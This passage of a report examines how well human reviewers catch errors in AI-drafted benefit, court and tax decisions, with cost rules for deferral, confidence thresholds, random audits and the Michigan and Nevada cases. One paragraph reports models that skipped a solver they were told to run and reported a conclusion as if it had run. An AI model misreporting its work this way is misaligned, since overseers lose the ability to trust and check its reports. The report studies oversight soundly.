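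The break-even rates are also close to the caseworkers' own error rates, as the formula predicts for people who override at random. Other results from the experiment also suggest random overriding. Caseworkers' estimates of their chatbot's accuracy had almost no correlation with its real accuracy (0.04). They reported following about 70% of the suggestions, and their rate of agreement didn't vary significantly with the chatbot's quality. Years of experience made little difference. The best predictor of a caseworker's score was how accurate they believed the chatbot to be, presumably because those who trusted it more followed it more often, and it was usually right.

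So the same people followed some wrong suggestions and ignored some correct ones. Telling them to be more sceptical would probably have reduced the first error and increased the second. Gosciak and colleagues note that warnings about a chatbot's limits have not worked well in earlier research and can reduce trust in correct suggestions. They consider ignored correct suggestions the bigger problem as chatbots improve, and the numbers support this view. However, a chatbot that misreads a rule may give the same wrong answer for every client the rule affects, while caseworkers' own mistakes are more scattered.

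The experiment may make reviewers look worse than they are. The researchers asked caseworkers not to use Google, other chatbots or any other outside tools, so they could check suggestions only against memory. Experts had picked the most plausible wrong suggestions available. No real client depended on the answers, and 37% of the participants failed an attention check. Choosing an answer with a suggestion alongside also differs from signing off a decision. Officials might check more carefully with the file open and a claimant's rent at stake, but they might not if they had hundreds of drafts to clear.

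In other ways the conditions favored the chatbot. Caseworkers didn't have to write their own prompts, and multiple-choice questions are easier for a chatbot than open ones. On a sample of the questions, Nava's chatbot scored 85% when given the answer options and 76% without them.

### A tool that Colorado's adjudicators liked

The adjudicators in the Colorado trial knew their field better, and the tool they tested didn't answer legal questions. According to Magesh and colleagues, it suggests topics to follow up in an unemployment claim, then drafts questions for the worker or the employer, which the adjudicator edits. Claimants' data had to stay on the agency's own systems, so the researchers used a small open model, Llama 3 8B, and trained it on questions that experienced adjudicators had written.

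The eight adjudicators each worked on real past claims, alternating between weeks with and without the tool. Together they produced 788 sets of questions. Members of the agency's quality team then compared pairs of sets for the same claim without knowing whether the tool had been used.

All eight adjudicators found the tool useful, and six said they would use it regularly, but only half thought it saved time. It saved them an average of four seconds per draft, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.8). Adjudicators said the tool let them handle simple claims quickly, but that editing on complex claims used up the time they had saved. The quality team had no clear preference between drafts written with the tool and those written without it (p = 0.37).

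The tool looked much better when compared with the agency's past work. The quality team preferred the model's unedited drafts in 54% of comparisons and the questions the agency had originally sent in 31%. Magesh and colleagues say that the model "significantly outperformed" the old questions, but with only 90 comparisons, the difference was not statistically significant at the usual threshold (p = 0.1).

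More importantly, questions from adjudicators working *without* the tool during the trial also beat the old questions, by 56% to 26%. These adjudicators may have been better than average, they had no backlog, and they may have taken more care because they were in a study. An agency that had only compared its work before and after introducing the tool would probably have credited the tool with this improvement.

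The difference is already missing from publicity about the trial. *Colorado Puts AI to the Test for Unemployment Claims*, published by Arnold Ventures, one of the trial's funders, praises the evaluation's rigour but refers to a tool that "speeds up unemployment decisions". The trial didn't measure how long decisions took.

Human review worked well in Colorado. Adjudicators used 22% of the model's drafts unchanged and almost never discarded one, and the quality team clearly preferred the edited drafts to the unedited ones. However, adjudicators did just as well when they worked without the model.

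The tool may help weaker staff more than the average shows. Two adjudicators said it often suggested topics they would have missed, and the quality team strongly preferred the drafts they wrote with it. Their drafts were worse than their colleagues' without the tool, but just as good with it. Two people aren't much evidence, but if the pattern is real, the tool would help most when an agency has to hire many beginners at once, as agencies did during the pandemic.

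### Checking court papers against quotations

The most encouraging result for human review comes from debt cases. When someone doesn't respond to a lawsuit, the party suing can ask for a default judgment, which is a win without a trial. In California, a company that has bought an old debt must first show, among other things, that it owns the debt and sued within four years of the last payment. Court staff have a few minutes to check each case file, which averages about 55 pages.

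*AI Assistance for Court Review of Default Judgments* (Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues) describes an assistant that runs on GPT-4.1. It recommends whether to treat each of seven requirements as satisfied and quotes the passages it relied on. Software checks that each quotation appears in the file, and the reviewer can click through to the page.

The researchers trained 66 law students for 80 minutes and gave each 12 cases, with up to ten minutes per case. Students with the assistant got 4.9 percentage points more of the requirements right than students without it, a relative gain of 5.6%. They also spent 12.6 seconds (25.9%) less per requirement.

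| Requirement | Students alone | Assistant alone | Students with assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date of last payment and time limit | 78% | 86% | 88% |
| Balance when the lender wrote off the debt | 86% | 94% | 94% |
| Debtor's address | 86% | 89% | 91% |
| Chain of ownership | 87% | 92% | 92% |
| Evidence that the debtor agreed to the debt | 95% | 96% | 98% |
| Sworn declaration | 96% | 98% | 99% |
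| Amount requested matches the complaint | 90% | 93% | 90% |

Worledge and colleagues emphasise that students with the assistant generally did better than students alone or the assistant alone. The advantage over students alone is well supported. But the advantage over the assistant alone averages only about half a percentage point across the seven requirements, and the paper reports no significance test for it. In the formula's terms, the students corrected about as many errors as they introduced, which is still much better than the caseworkers did.

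Overall accuracy can miss what matters to the debtor. In the last row, students were about as accurate with the assistant as without it, but they made different errors. In 19 of the cases they reviewed, the creditor requested something that its complaint didn't support. Students with the assistant caught 18 of these and students without it caught 11. Students with the assistant also rejected slightly more valid requests, which cancelled out the gain in overall accuracy. A court would probably accept that trade-off, since a creditor can correct its papers after a rejection, but a debtor who never appeared is unlikely to object to an unsupported request. However, students with the assistant caught slightly fewer of the defects in addresses and written-off balances.

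The students were new to this work, and they had a checklist and more time than court staff get. They also used the assistant for only a few hours. Someone who has found its answers correct for months may stop clicking on the quotations, and a short study can't detect that.

### Judges in Pakistan

A much larger trial, reported in *Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026), measured how an AI assistant affected a court system's output. The researchers built the assistant, JudgeGPT, for Pakistan's trial courts using OpenAI's GPT-4 models and a library of about 129,000 rulings and statutes. They randomly assigned 1,559 judges to three groups: 1,197 received the assistant and training on how to use it, including how to check its citations; 180 received the assistant and a general course on law and technology; and 182 took only the general course.

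The training greatly increased judges' use of the assistant. Judges who had the training sent about 212 prompts each, compared with about 25 from judges who had the assistant and the general course. The training also led those who had it to ask for more summaries and improvements to their writing, and to ask fewer open-ended legal questions, where invented citations are more likely and checking takes longer.

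Districts with more trained judges resolved more cases. In the median district, about a fifth of the judges had received the assistant and training by spring 2024, and the researchers estimate that this led to 1,848 extra resolved cases a year, or 6.3% of the average district's total. There is weak evidence that appeals per 1,000 resolved cases fell slightly. The written judgments didn't get measurably worse.

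The estimate for resolved cases is surprisingly large. If the whole gain came from the trained fifth of judges, each would have had to resolve about 30% more cases (6.3% ÷ 20%). Trained judges sent the assistant only about five prompts a week, while the average judge in the study decided 115 cases a month. The order in which volunteers got the assistant was random, but the share of trained judges in a district also depended on how many had volunteered. Districts with more volunteers may have been about to improve anyway, although their earlier trends don't suggest it. The court records cover only one year after the training began, and they don't show whether the assistant would have raised output without the training.

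The trial provides even less evidence about whether judges catch the assistant's errors. Many people who wrongly lose a case don't appeal, and the higher courts will take years to decide how many of these judgments to reverse. About a fifth of prompts asked the assistant to do a substantive part of the judge's job, such as assessing what the decision should be or writing an order with little guidance. Mehmood and colleagues didn't measure how often judges corrected the assistant's answers to these prompts.

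### How often people are wrong without a model

Unaided officials make many mistakes, so a model with imperfect review may still do better than they do. But the figures on officials' mistakes are hard to compare with model scores because the two measure different things.

Food assistance has the most regular measurements of payment errors. USDA (2026), the US agriculture department, put the national payment error rate for the 2025 fiscal year at 10.62%, above the 6% threshold that Congress set. This rate combines overpayments and underpayments, and it measures money rather than the share of cases that officials got wrong. Some of the errors occur because households report their income incorrectly. APHSA (2026), which represents state agencies, cautions that the rate is complex and can fluctuate significantly.

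Denials seem to be wrong more often. Magesh and colleagues cite federal data in which 44% of food-assistance denials were incorrect. That measure includes procedural errors, so some of those households may still have been ineligible. They also cite an old estimate by government auditors that 20% to 40% of decisions in the federal workers' compensation system were wrong.

Courts do no better with default judgments. Worledge and colleagues audited 100 debt cases in which a California court had granted a default judgment. In 37, the court should have made the creditor amend its papers first. It should have reduced the amount in four cases and refused the judgment in another four. In a separate sample of 100 requests, six had defects serious enough for refusal, but the court rejected none of them on those grounds.

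Lawyers and accountants face no routine audit like the one for food assistance, so nobody can say with much confidence how often their advice is wrong. This makes it hard to use professional advice as the standard for a chatbot, or to support the claim that chatbots already do better than professionals.

Deciding whether to introduce a model with human review therefore requires three error rates: the person's alone, the model's alone, and the person's when reviewing the model's answers. Many evaluations report only one or two. In the caseworker experiment, caseworkers who reviewed chatbot answers were more accurate than unaided caseworkers, who were 49% accurate, but less accurate than the better chatbots alone.

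### Why the results differ

The Pakistani trial didn't measure accuracy case by case, but the other three studies allow a rough comparison.

| Reviewers | Alone, compared with the model alone | With the model, compared with working alone | With the model, compared with the model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers with a good chatbot | Much worse | Better | Worse |
| Law students checking debt cases | Slightly worse | Better | About the same |
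| Colorado adjudicators | Better | About the same | Better |

These results depend partly on whether the person or the model was better at the task. The caseworkers were worse than a good chatbot at answering the test questions, so they did better when they accepted its answers than when they overruled them. The adjudicators wrote better questions than a small model did, so they could improve its drafts but had little to learn from them. A tool that helps a beginner may therefore not help an expert in the same office, but the expert's review of its output may be much more useful than the beginner's.

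The reviewers also differed in what they could check. Law students who doubted the date of last payment could click on the quotation and read the bank record, while caseworkers who doubted a suggestion about medical travel had nothing to consult. The law students' assistant saved the most time on requirements that otherwise meant searching many pages for a particular fact, and Worledge and colleagues suggest using such tools where checking an answer is faster than finding it.

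However, a quotation can confirm only that a document contains a date, not that the rest of the file is consistent with it. When STARA presented Michigan's obsolete benefit formula as current law, a quotation from the statute would still have been genuine. Gosciak and colleagues are now testing whether citations make caseworkers more accurate. Citations may explain the law students' better results, but this is only a plausible guess until someone varies the citations while keeping everything else the same.

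It may also matter whether the model offers a conclusion or a question. An adjudicator can see that one of five draft questions is irrelevant and delete it, and a bad question that slips through wastes some of the claimant's time. With a confidently worded refusal of a claim, the adjudicator has to work out what might be wrong. SPEC's lists of missing facts are more like the draft questions.

Working conditions also affect how well people review answers, and trials tend to offer better conditions than reviewers have in practice. The Colorado adjudicators had no backlog, while staff at the California court may have as little as four minutes for a case. Agencies can make effective review more likely by choosing which cases a person sees, but the reviewer still needs time to read them.

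### Whether requiring review can make things worse

Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, argues that requiring human review can do harm even when reviewers do their best. His article *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) examines 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies assume they can. They defer to bad recommendations and override good ones, and explaining the algorithm to them doesn't reliably help.

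He also argues that an agency that would hesitate to let a flawed tool refuse benefits may buy it anyway if a caseworker has to approve each refusal. The requirement makes the purchase look responsible without improving the tool. When the tool then causes harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the caseworker, who made the final decision. If caseworkers catch only 18.5% of the errors, as in the Los Angeles experiment, they would take the blame for many mistakes they were unlikely to notice. In February 2025, Green added that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review (quoted by Hindi, 2025, in *Green*).

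The best-known evidence against Green's pessimism, which he discusses himself, comes from Allegheny County in Pennsylvania. Staff there use a risk score to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. For a time, a technical fault gave some families the wrong score, and staff overrode many of the mistaken recommendations. They had other information about the families, while the Los Angeles caseworkers had no other information about their questions. Worledge and colleagues' results, which cover only an afternoon, also suggest that people can use a model's recommendations without becoming less accurate.

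Others accept much of the evidence but conclude that oversight can work if it is well designed. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) judges oversight by whether it reduces risk, and says an effective overseer needs four things: the power to change the outcome, enough understanding of the system and the situation, control over their own actions, and the right intentions. The Los Angeles caseworkers had the power to choose any answer, but they lacked enough understanding because they had no sources to consult. An official who understands that a refusal is wrong but can't stop the letter isn't an effective overseer either.

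*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds that overseers need work that keeps them motivated and attentive, which approving drafts all day may not do. Laux (2023), in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*, assumes that overseers may be incompetent or have bad incentives, and proposes that institutions build in checks on them. *Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises European law for focusing on the companies that provide AI systems when it addresses overreliance, because a tool's design and the setting in which people use it also cause overreliance.

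These replies weaken Green's claim that people can't oversee algorithms, but they mostly support his complaint about policies that require a reviewer and don't address whether the review works. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) likewise says that effective oversight has to be deliberate and that organisations need ways to measure it. An agency could test its motives by asking whether it would still use the model if reviewers caught none of its errors. If it wouldn't, the case for the model depends entirely on d, and the agency should know d before it sends any letters.

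Green wants agencies to justify using an algorithm at all, to produce evidence that any human oversight they rely on works, and to get public approval before they start. He doesn't propose simply removing the human and letting the algorithm decide. Worledge and colleagues plan to do part of what Green asks by studying their assistant at the California court for a year before it goes into permanent use.

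## Choosing which cases a person must review

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to draft a thousand decisions a week and has five reviewers, each with 35 hours a week to check them. If they read every draft, they can spend about ten minutes on each, which is long enough to spot an arithmetic error but not to phone an employer and ask who else took a pay cut. If they read only 175 drafts, they can spend an hour on each.

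An agency that sends out 1,000 model-written drafts a week without review saves little beyond the reviewers' salaries. If 5% of the drafts are wrong and each error does $5,000 of harm, the errors do $250,000 of harm a week.

The agency therefore has to choose which drafts to review, and two measures describe how well it chooses. *Coverage* is the share of cases that the model answers without a person, and *selective risk* is the error rate among those cases. If reviewers pick 175 of the 1,000 drafts at random, coverage is 82.5% and selective risk stays at 5%, which leaves about 41 wrong decisions that nobody has read. If their 175 drafts include 30 of the 50 wrong ones, the other 825 contain only 20 errors, and selective risk falls to 2.4% for the same amount of review work.

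A vendor can advertise a very low selective risk by sending nearly everything to a person, so a buyer should ask for both figures.

### When a review is worth its cost

Let p be the chance that the model's answer is wrong, q the chance that the answer is wrong after review, L the cost of an error and c the cost of a review. Without review, the expected cost of a case is pL. With review, it is qL + c. Review is therefore worthwhile when pL is greater than qL + c, or

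(p − q)L > c

To take invented values, suppose p is 5%, q is 2%, an error costs $5,000, and a review costs $60, about an hour of a caseworker's time. The expected saving is

(5% − 2%) × $5,000 = $150

That is more than $60, so the agency should review the case. The net gain is $90. Review stops being worthwhile if p falls to 3.2% while q stays at 2%, or if L falls to $2,000 with the original p and q.

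*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to Chow, who in 1970 weighed the penalty for a wrong classification against the penalty for declining to classify. The simplest versions apply a fixed penalty to every case passed to a person and ignore how well that person will do. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) notes that when the rule accounts for the person's performance, the best cases to pass on aren't always the ones where the model is least certain.

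For example, suppose a claim depends on a vague legal standard, and on such claims the model is wrong 30% of the time and reviewers 29%. Review saves $50 on average, less than the $60 it costs. In another claim, the model may have misread a bank statement. The model is wrong on 8% of such claims, but a reviewer who has the statement is wrong on only 1%, so review saves $350 on average. An agency that ranked drafts only by the model's chance of error would send the reviewer to the first claim instead of the second.

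Even a free review does harm if q is higher than p, as it was for the Los Angeles caseworkers who overruled a good chatbot.

The rule also assumes that the agency can do as many reviews as it likes. With only 175 hours a week, it should rank the drafts by (p − q)L and work down the list until the time runs out, which may leave some worthwhile reviews undone.

### Wrong refusals and overpayments

Using a single value of L assumes that all errors cost the same, but wrongly refusing a claim and wrongly paying one rarely do. A reviewer can also replace one kind of error with the other. Suppose a wrong refusal costs $5,000 and an overpayment costs $1,000, because the agency gets some of the money back. Every draft has a 5% chance of being wrong. After review, 1% of cases end in a wrong refusal and 1% in an overpayment, whether the draft refused or approved the claim.

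For a draft refusal, review prevents some wrong refusals and creates a few overpayments:

(5% − 1%) × $5,000 − 1% × $1,000 = $190

For a draft approval, it's the other way round:

(5% − 1%) × $1,000 − 1% × $5,000 = −$10

Reviewing refusals is worth the $60 it costs per case. Reviewing approvals does more harm than good, even without counting the reviewer's time, because reviewers occasionally take a benefit away from someone who is eligible. Some laws exempt favourable decisions from human review.

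The $5,000 is the least certain number here. A claimant with savings may lose only the $4,000 from ten weeks without a $400 weekly benefit, but one who misses the rent in week three may also lose a home. Some harms are far outside any such range. Afane and colleagues note that Michigan's automated unemployment system falsely accused more than 20,000 people of fraud, and that at least one of them took her own life after facing $50,000 in penalties.

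The agency also pays for the review, while the claimant bears most of the harm from a wrong refusal, so the agency has a reason to set L too low. Even if the agency doesn't set L, its choice of which reviews to skip implies a value. If it skips a $60 review that would cut the chance of a wrong refusal by three percentage points, it has in effect valued that refusal at less than $2,000. It may as well publish the figure so that claimants can challenge it.

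### Putting prices on tax errors

Tax statutes set at least some of the penalties for errors. *Language Models and Logic Programs for Trustworthy Tax Reasoning* (Jurayj, Holzenberger and Van Durme, 2026) uses these penalties to work out the cost of relying on a model for the 100 calculation problems in SARA, a simplified tax code.

Models either answered directly or wrote a Prolog program for both the rules and the facts, as in DeonticBench. In a third set-up, people had already written the rules in Prolog, and the model translated only the facts, after seeing correct translations of the five most similar cases.

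The program-writing systems give no answer if the program crashes, produces output in the wrong format or runs for more than ten seconds. Stricter versions solve each case twice and give an answer only if the two results match. None of these tests checks for missing facts.

Jurayj and colleagues then priced each outcome:

- Declining costs $270, the tax agency's figure for what an average American spends on filing.
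- Overstating the tax costs the taxpayer the whole excess.
- Understating it costs a penalty of 20% of the shortfall, but only if the shortfall is more than $5,000 and more than 10% of the tax owed. A smaller shortfall costs nothing.

The average over the 100 cases is the "break-even price", the lowest price a company could charge if it covered its customers' losses and sent the declined cases to an expert. The table shows some results, with coverage and selective risk calculated from the paper's counts.

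| System | Coverage | Selective risk | Cost per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every case goes to an expert | 0% | – | $270.00 |
| o3, direct answer | 100% | 44.0% | $6,431.84 |
| o3 writes rules and facts | 90% | 16.7% | $47.43 |
| GPT-4.1 with hand-written rules, one run | 95% | 8.4% | $247.99 |
| GPT-4.1 with hand-written rules, two runs must match | 86% | 5.8% | $40.08 |
| GPT-4.1 with hand-written rules, must match a direct answer | 47% | 0% | $143.10 |
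| GPT-5 with hand-written rules, one run | 95% | 9.5% | $15.78 |
| GPT-5 with hand-written rules, two runs must match | 90% | 6.7% | $29.28 |

The size of the errors matters far more than their number. GPT-4.1 answering directly got fewer cases right than o3 (48 versus 56), but its errors were smaller and it cost $532.84 per case, about a twelfth as much.

A second run was an excellent purchase for GPT-4.1. It led to nine more deferrals, which cost $2,430 over the 100 cases, and it cut the cost of errors from $23,449 to $228. For GPT-5 it was a waste of money. The second run removed three errors at the price of five more deferrals, but the remaining errors still cost $228 in total. The three that it removed had therefore cost nothing, presumably because they were underpayments too small for a penalty. (The paper's text credits the $15.78 to the version with two matching runs, but its results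 table gives that figure to the single run.)

Only one system in the table made no errors in the cases it answered. It sends more than half of the cases to an expert, so it costs more than three times as much as the system that uses the same model and made five errors. A taxpayer who is very afraid of an audit might still prefer it.

These prices favour the model in several ways. The $270 counts money spent but leaves out the 13 hours of the taxpayer's time in the same official estimate, so deferral looks cheaper than it is. The total also leaves out the work of writing the rules by hand. The formula assumes that the expert is always right, so q is zero. It also assigns no cost to a modest underpayment. If Alice overpays by $1,924, the formula counts the full amount, but it counts nothing if she underpays by that much, although she would owe interest and perhaps a negligence penalty. Jurayj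 and colleagues assume that using an AI system isn't negligent in itself.

The results are also fragile, because one large mistake can dominate a set of 100 cases. GPT-4.1's figure of $247.99 has a margin of error of plus or minus $341.76. Jurayj and colleagues don't recommend that people file their taxes this way. They hope that such systems will let one person complete many filings more quickly.

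### What a program or a quotation lets a reviewer check

A program can make each review quicker because it lists the facts and rules it uses, and its answer follows from them. Jurayj and colleagues point out that a model's answer is not guaranteed to follow from its written reasoning, because the model may have reached it some other way. A reviewer who has the program can skip the arithmetic and check whether the facts include Alice's son.

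But a program can calculate correctly from the wrong rule. US tax law lets people who sell their home keep some of the gain untaxed, normally up to $250,000 per person. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (Yadamsuren, Platt and Diaz, 2025) examines the case of a husband who had owned and lived in his house since 1996. He married in January 1999 and sold the house a year later because his wife's job had moved. She had lived there for only one of the two years that the law requires.

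People who must move for work can get a reduced limit, but the statute specifies only that the calculation starts from one limit or another, "whichever is applicable". Depending on the reading, the couple can exclude either $500,000 or $375,000, which is his full $250,000 and half of hers. A program can compute either figure without a mistake, and a model could quote the same words to support both. A regulation has since settled on $375,000, but a reviewer who compared the program only with the statute would not learn this. This kind of check helps least where choosing the right rule is the hard part, as Dou and colleagues found it to be in legal domains.

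A wrong program can also produce a right answer. Xiao and Cai found an example among DeonticBench's reference programs, which people might take as a model of how to encode the law. In that example, Alice supports her father, Bob, so she should get two exemptions of $2,000, one for herself and one for him. The program counts Bob twice and leaves out Alice. The total is still $4,000, so a reviewer who checks only the result will pass it. For a taxpayer with no dependants, the same logic would give no exemption.

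The reviewer also needs to know that the program ran. In *Know Your Limits*, Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues (2026) asked five models to translate clauses from confidentiality agreements into formal logic, run a solver and report the result. All five sometimes skipped the solver and reported a conclusion different from the one it would have given. Skipping the solver often gave better results. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 83.0% this way, against 74.5% when the researchers ran the solver on its translations. But a reviewer who reads such an answer is checking a calculation that never took place. An office can avoid this by running the program on its own system and keeping the output.

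More detail doesn't always improve a review. *Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) varied how much detail accompanied an answer in 19 compliance tasks, using language models as reviewers. The reviewers caught nearly all the errors however much detail they saw, since the evidence against a wrong answer was always in view, but elaborate traces led some of them to reject more correct answers. People may react differently, and a tired caseworker might well be impressed by a long trace.

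### Signals that an answer may be wrong

To use the rule, an agency needs an estimate of p for each case. The easiest way to get one is to prompt the model for a confidence rating.

A model's stated confidence isn't much use on its own, but an agency can correct it by checking how often past answers with the same stated confidence were right. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which a small model, Qwen2.5-14B, answered a legal question about domestic violence with 90% confidence. The correction lowered this to 69.6%, just under the 70.2% needed to skip human review, so the question went to a person. The model's answer was wrong, and with a slightly lower threshold it would have gone out without review.

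Models differ in how well their confidence predicts their errors. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems on audits of hospital records and looked for the policy that would reach a chosen level of reliability with the least human review. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own (72.8% and 72.5%), but to reach 76%, clinicians had to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and only 29.6% of Sonnet's. An agency that chose between them on accuracy alone could need about a third more reviews.

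A single threshold can also be unfair. *One Threshold Does Not Fit All Languages* (2026) reports that a shared threshold for a text classifier let too many errors through in the languages the classifier handled worst. Separate thresholds fixed this, but people then had to review a much larger share of cases in some languages. A benefits agency could easily have the same problem with claims in Spanish or Vietnamese, and the overall error rate wouldn't reveal it.

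Another good reason to have a person review a case is that the model changes its answer when asked the same question again. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025) asked leading models of the time 500 hard questions from real cases, with randomness set as low as possible. The models sometimes said that one party should win and, when asked the identical question again, that the other should.

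A model giving the same answer repeatedly is only weak evidence that the answer is right. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) had models answer graduate-level science questions dozens of times each. When GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time, that answer was wrong in 48% of cases. Asking a different company's model is a limited check, because two models can make the same mistakes. On 14 of 46 questions, GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong, and on ten of those they chose the same wrong option, about twice as often as chance would predict. The questions were hard and most of the models were older, so the 48% figure is a poor guide to how often models get routine tax returns wrong.

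Comparing repeated runs is an especially poor way to detect faulty input. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, inserted contradictions into SARA cases, such as a couple who file both jointly and separately. The four most accurate models usually still gave the answer to the original case. Disagreement between three runs flagged only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, although most of the models ran with little randomness, which made disagreement less likely. The same models flagged 75% to 83% when asked to check the facts for conflicts instead of solving the case. Declining the flagged cases lowered accuracy on sound cases by at most about five percentage points.

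The check performed well given that it adds only one question. It did worst on conflicts about dependants, catching between 30% and 59% of them, partly because a person can have a child but no dependants.

The same check was useless for finding missing facts, because it reported them in 80% of the sound cases. SARA's descriptions leave out details such as age and blindness that a strict reader might want. A checklist drawn from the agency's guide can be more selective, as SPEC was in the Colorado study. Unlike a confidence score, it also shows the reviewer what to ask.

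SPEC was 89% accurate on both complete and incomplete cases, but its selective risk, the error rate among the cases it decided, is less impressive. It correctly decided about 99 of the 111 complete cases but also decided about 15 cases that it should have deferred. So at least 13% of its decisions were errors, and up to 21% if it decided the other complete cases wrongly instead of deferring them. If 87% of claims were incomplete, the share for which Colorado's adjudicators sought more facts, about 45% of SPEC's decisions would lack a fact they needed. Some of those decisions would be right by luck, but an agency shouldn't send them out without a person reading them.

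### Random audits

All of these signals miss some errors, and an agency that reviews only flagged cases will never learn how many. Appeals reveal a few of the missed errors, but the only other way to find them is to check a random sample of unflagged cases.

An audit in *Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) found 510 answers with an average confidence of about 92%, of which about 1% were correct. They averaged almost exactly 1,024 tokens, which suggests that the model hit a length limit before finishing. A one-line filter can catch such answers, but only after someone has noticed the problem.

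*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) combines the two kinds of review. A person checks every case where the model's confidence is below a threshold, plus a random share of the rest. If that share is 5%, each error found in a random check represents about 20 errors among the cases above the threshold, so the software raises the threshold sharply. When a reviewer finds an error in a case below the threshold, the software lowers the threshold slightly. With a 5% share, if the agency wants no more than 10% of the model's errors to escape review, each increase is 170 times as large as each decrease.

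In the long run, the share of errors that go uncaught stays close to the target, however poor the confidence scores are. Poor scores only increase the number of reviews. Without any scores, the agency would have to review 90% of cases at random to meet the same target. But the method assumes that the auditor is always right and that every audit costs the same, neither of which is true of a benefits office. The guarantee is also weaker when errors are rare, and Gibbs and colleagues didn't test the method on legal decisions.

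Rare errors take a lot of audits to find. If a share r of the unflagged decisions is wrong, the chance that n random audits include at least one error is

1 − (1 − r)ⁿ

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) calculates that 17 audits give a 99% chance of finding a failure when a quarter of the work is faulty. At an error rate of 2%, an agency needs 149 audits for a 95% chance, or 299 if its auditors notice only half of the errors. Suppose the five reviewers spend 15 of their 175 hours a week on random audits. Even if they miss nothing, they need ten weeks to complete 149 audits, during which about 165 wrong decisions go out.

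The agency can get more from those hours by sampling some groups more heavily, such as refusals or claims in a particular language, as long as it corrects for this when it estimates the overall error rate. It should also have a second person audit some of the cases that a reviewer has passed, because without this audit it can estimate p but not q.

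## How review has worked in agencies and courts

Michigan's unemployment agency eventually carried out a far larger audit than the ones just described, rechecking more than 60,000 of its fraud findings. By then it had taken money from many of the people it had accused.

### Michigan's fraud findings

The findings came from MiDAS, a system the agency introduced in 2013. MiDAS was ordinary software, not a language model. It compared what claimants put on their applications with what their employers reported, and flagged mismatches. Michigan Public (2015) quoted a critic who said the system then produced a finding of fraud "without any human intervention". The penalty was four times the overpayment, plus interest, so someone accused of fraudulently collecting $2,000 in benefits could owe more than $10,000.

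Ordinary software can also wrongly flag a mismatch between two records as fraud, which requires intent. In most of the fraud findings that Michigan's unemployment agency later reversed, people had received money they weren't entitled to but hadn't meant to deceive anyone, according to the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017). In others, the employer had reported wages for a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and February and claimed benefits in March could seem to have been paid while unemployed.

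The agency rechecked 62,784 unappealed findings from October 2013 to August 2015. MiDAS had started all of them, and the agency had referred some to an investigator.

| Who made the original finding | Findings rechecked | Share reversed | Approximate number reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% | 34,200 |
| Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% | 9,900 |

Fraud findings were wrong about half as often when an investigator was involved, which is some evidence for human review. But 44% of those findings were still wrong, which would be unacceptable in any benefits office, whether or not it used a computer.

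The comparison is also imperfect because the agency didn't choose at random which cases to refer, and the table leaves out anyone an investigator cleared, since that person never got a penalty. Investigators may have stopped many false accusations, but the 44% covers only the findings they didn't stop.

Appeals corrected few of the errors because few people appealed. The agency counted 4,955 fraud cases from the period that went through an appeal, about 7% of the total. Appealing was generally worthwhile, since judges changed the agency's decision in 41% of all the cases they heard in the year to September 2016.

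Monitoring should have worked better. Michigan Public reported in 2015 that the agency had found more than 26,000 cases of fraud in 2014, over five times the yearly average. A supervisor could have seen from the annual totals alone that something had changed.

Published counts of the victims differ because the agency reviewed the cases in stages. Associated Press (2017) reported an early error rate of 93% in about 22,000 computer-only cases, or roughly 20,000 errors. Michigan Public's *Judge OKs list of people eligible for $20 million unemployment fraud settlement* (2023) gives the later figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused.

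The agency said in 2017 that it was refunding more than $20.8 million. A separate $20 million settlement got final approval only in January 2024, according to the Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court of Claims* (2024). It covers people from whom the state took money without giving them a chance to respond, about 3,000 of them according to Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024).

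Michigan also passed a law that bars the agency from finding fraud without human verification. The law would have stopped the findings made by computer alone, but not the 9,900 that an investigator had handled.

### Nevada's draft rulings

Nevada's unemployment agency uses a language model in appeals. A referee, an official who acts much like a judge, hears both sides and normally writes the ruling from scratch. Under the new system, a Google-run model drafts the ruling from the hearing transcript and the documents, and the referee must approve it. According to Gizmodo's *Google's AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits*, the model also retrieves material from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.

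State officials' accounts of the results are hard to reconcile. In May 2025, the agency's chief information officer, Carl Stanfield, said the tool was already in use and had cut hours of work to five minutes, according to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025). The agency's award entry that year, Nevada Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation's *Transforming Public Service* (2025), reported a cut in turnaround time of "up to 75%". CDO Magazine's *Nevada Uses AI to Slash Unemployment Claims Backlog* (2025) reported a 30-fold increase in speed and 99.99% accuracy.

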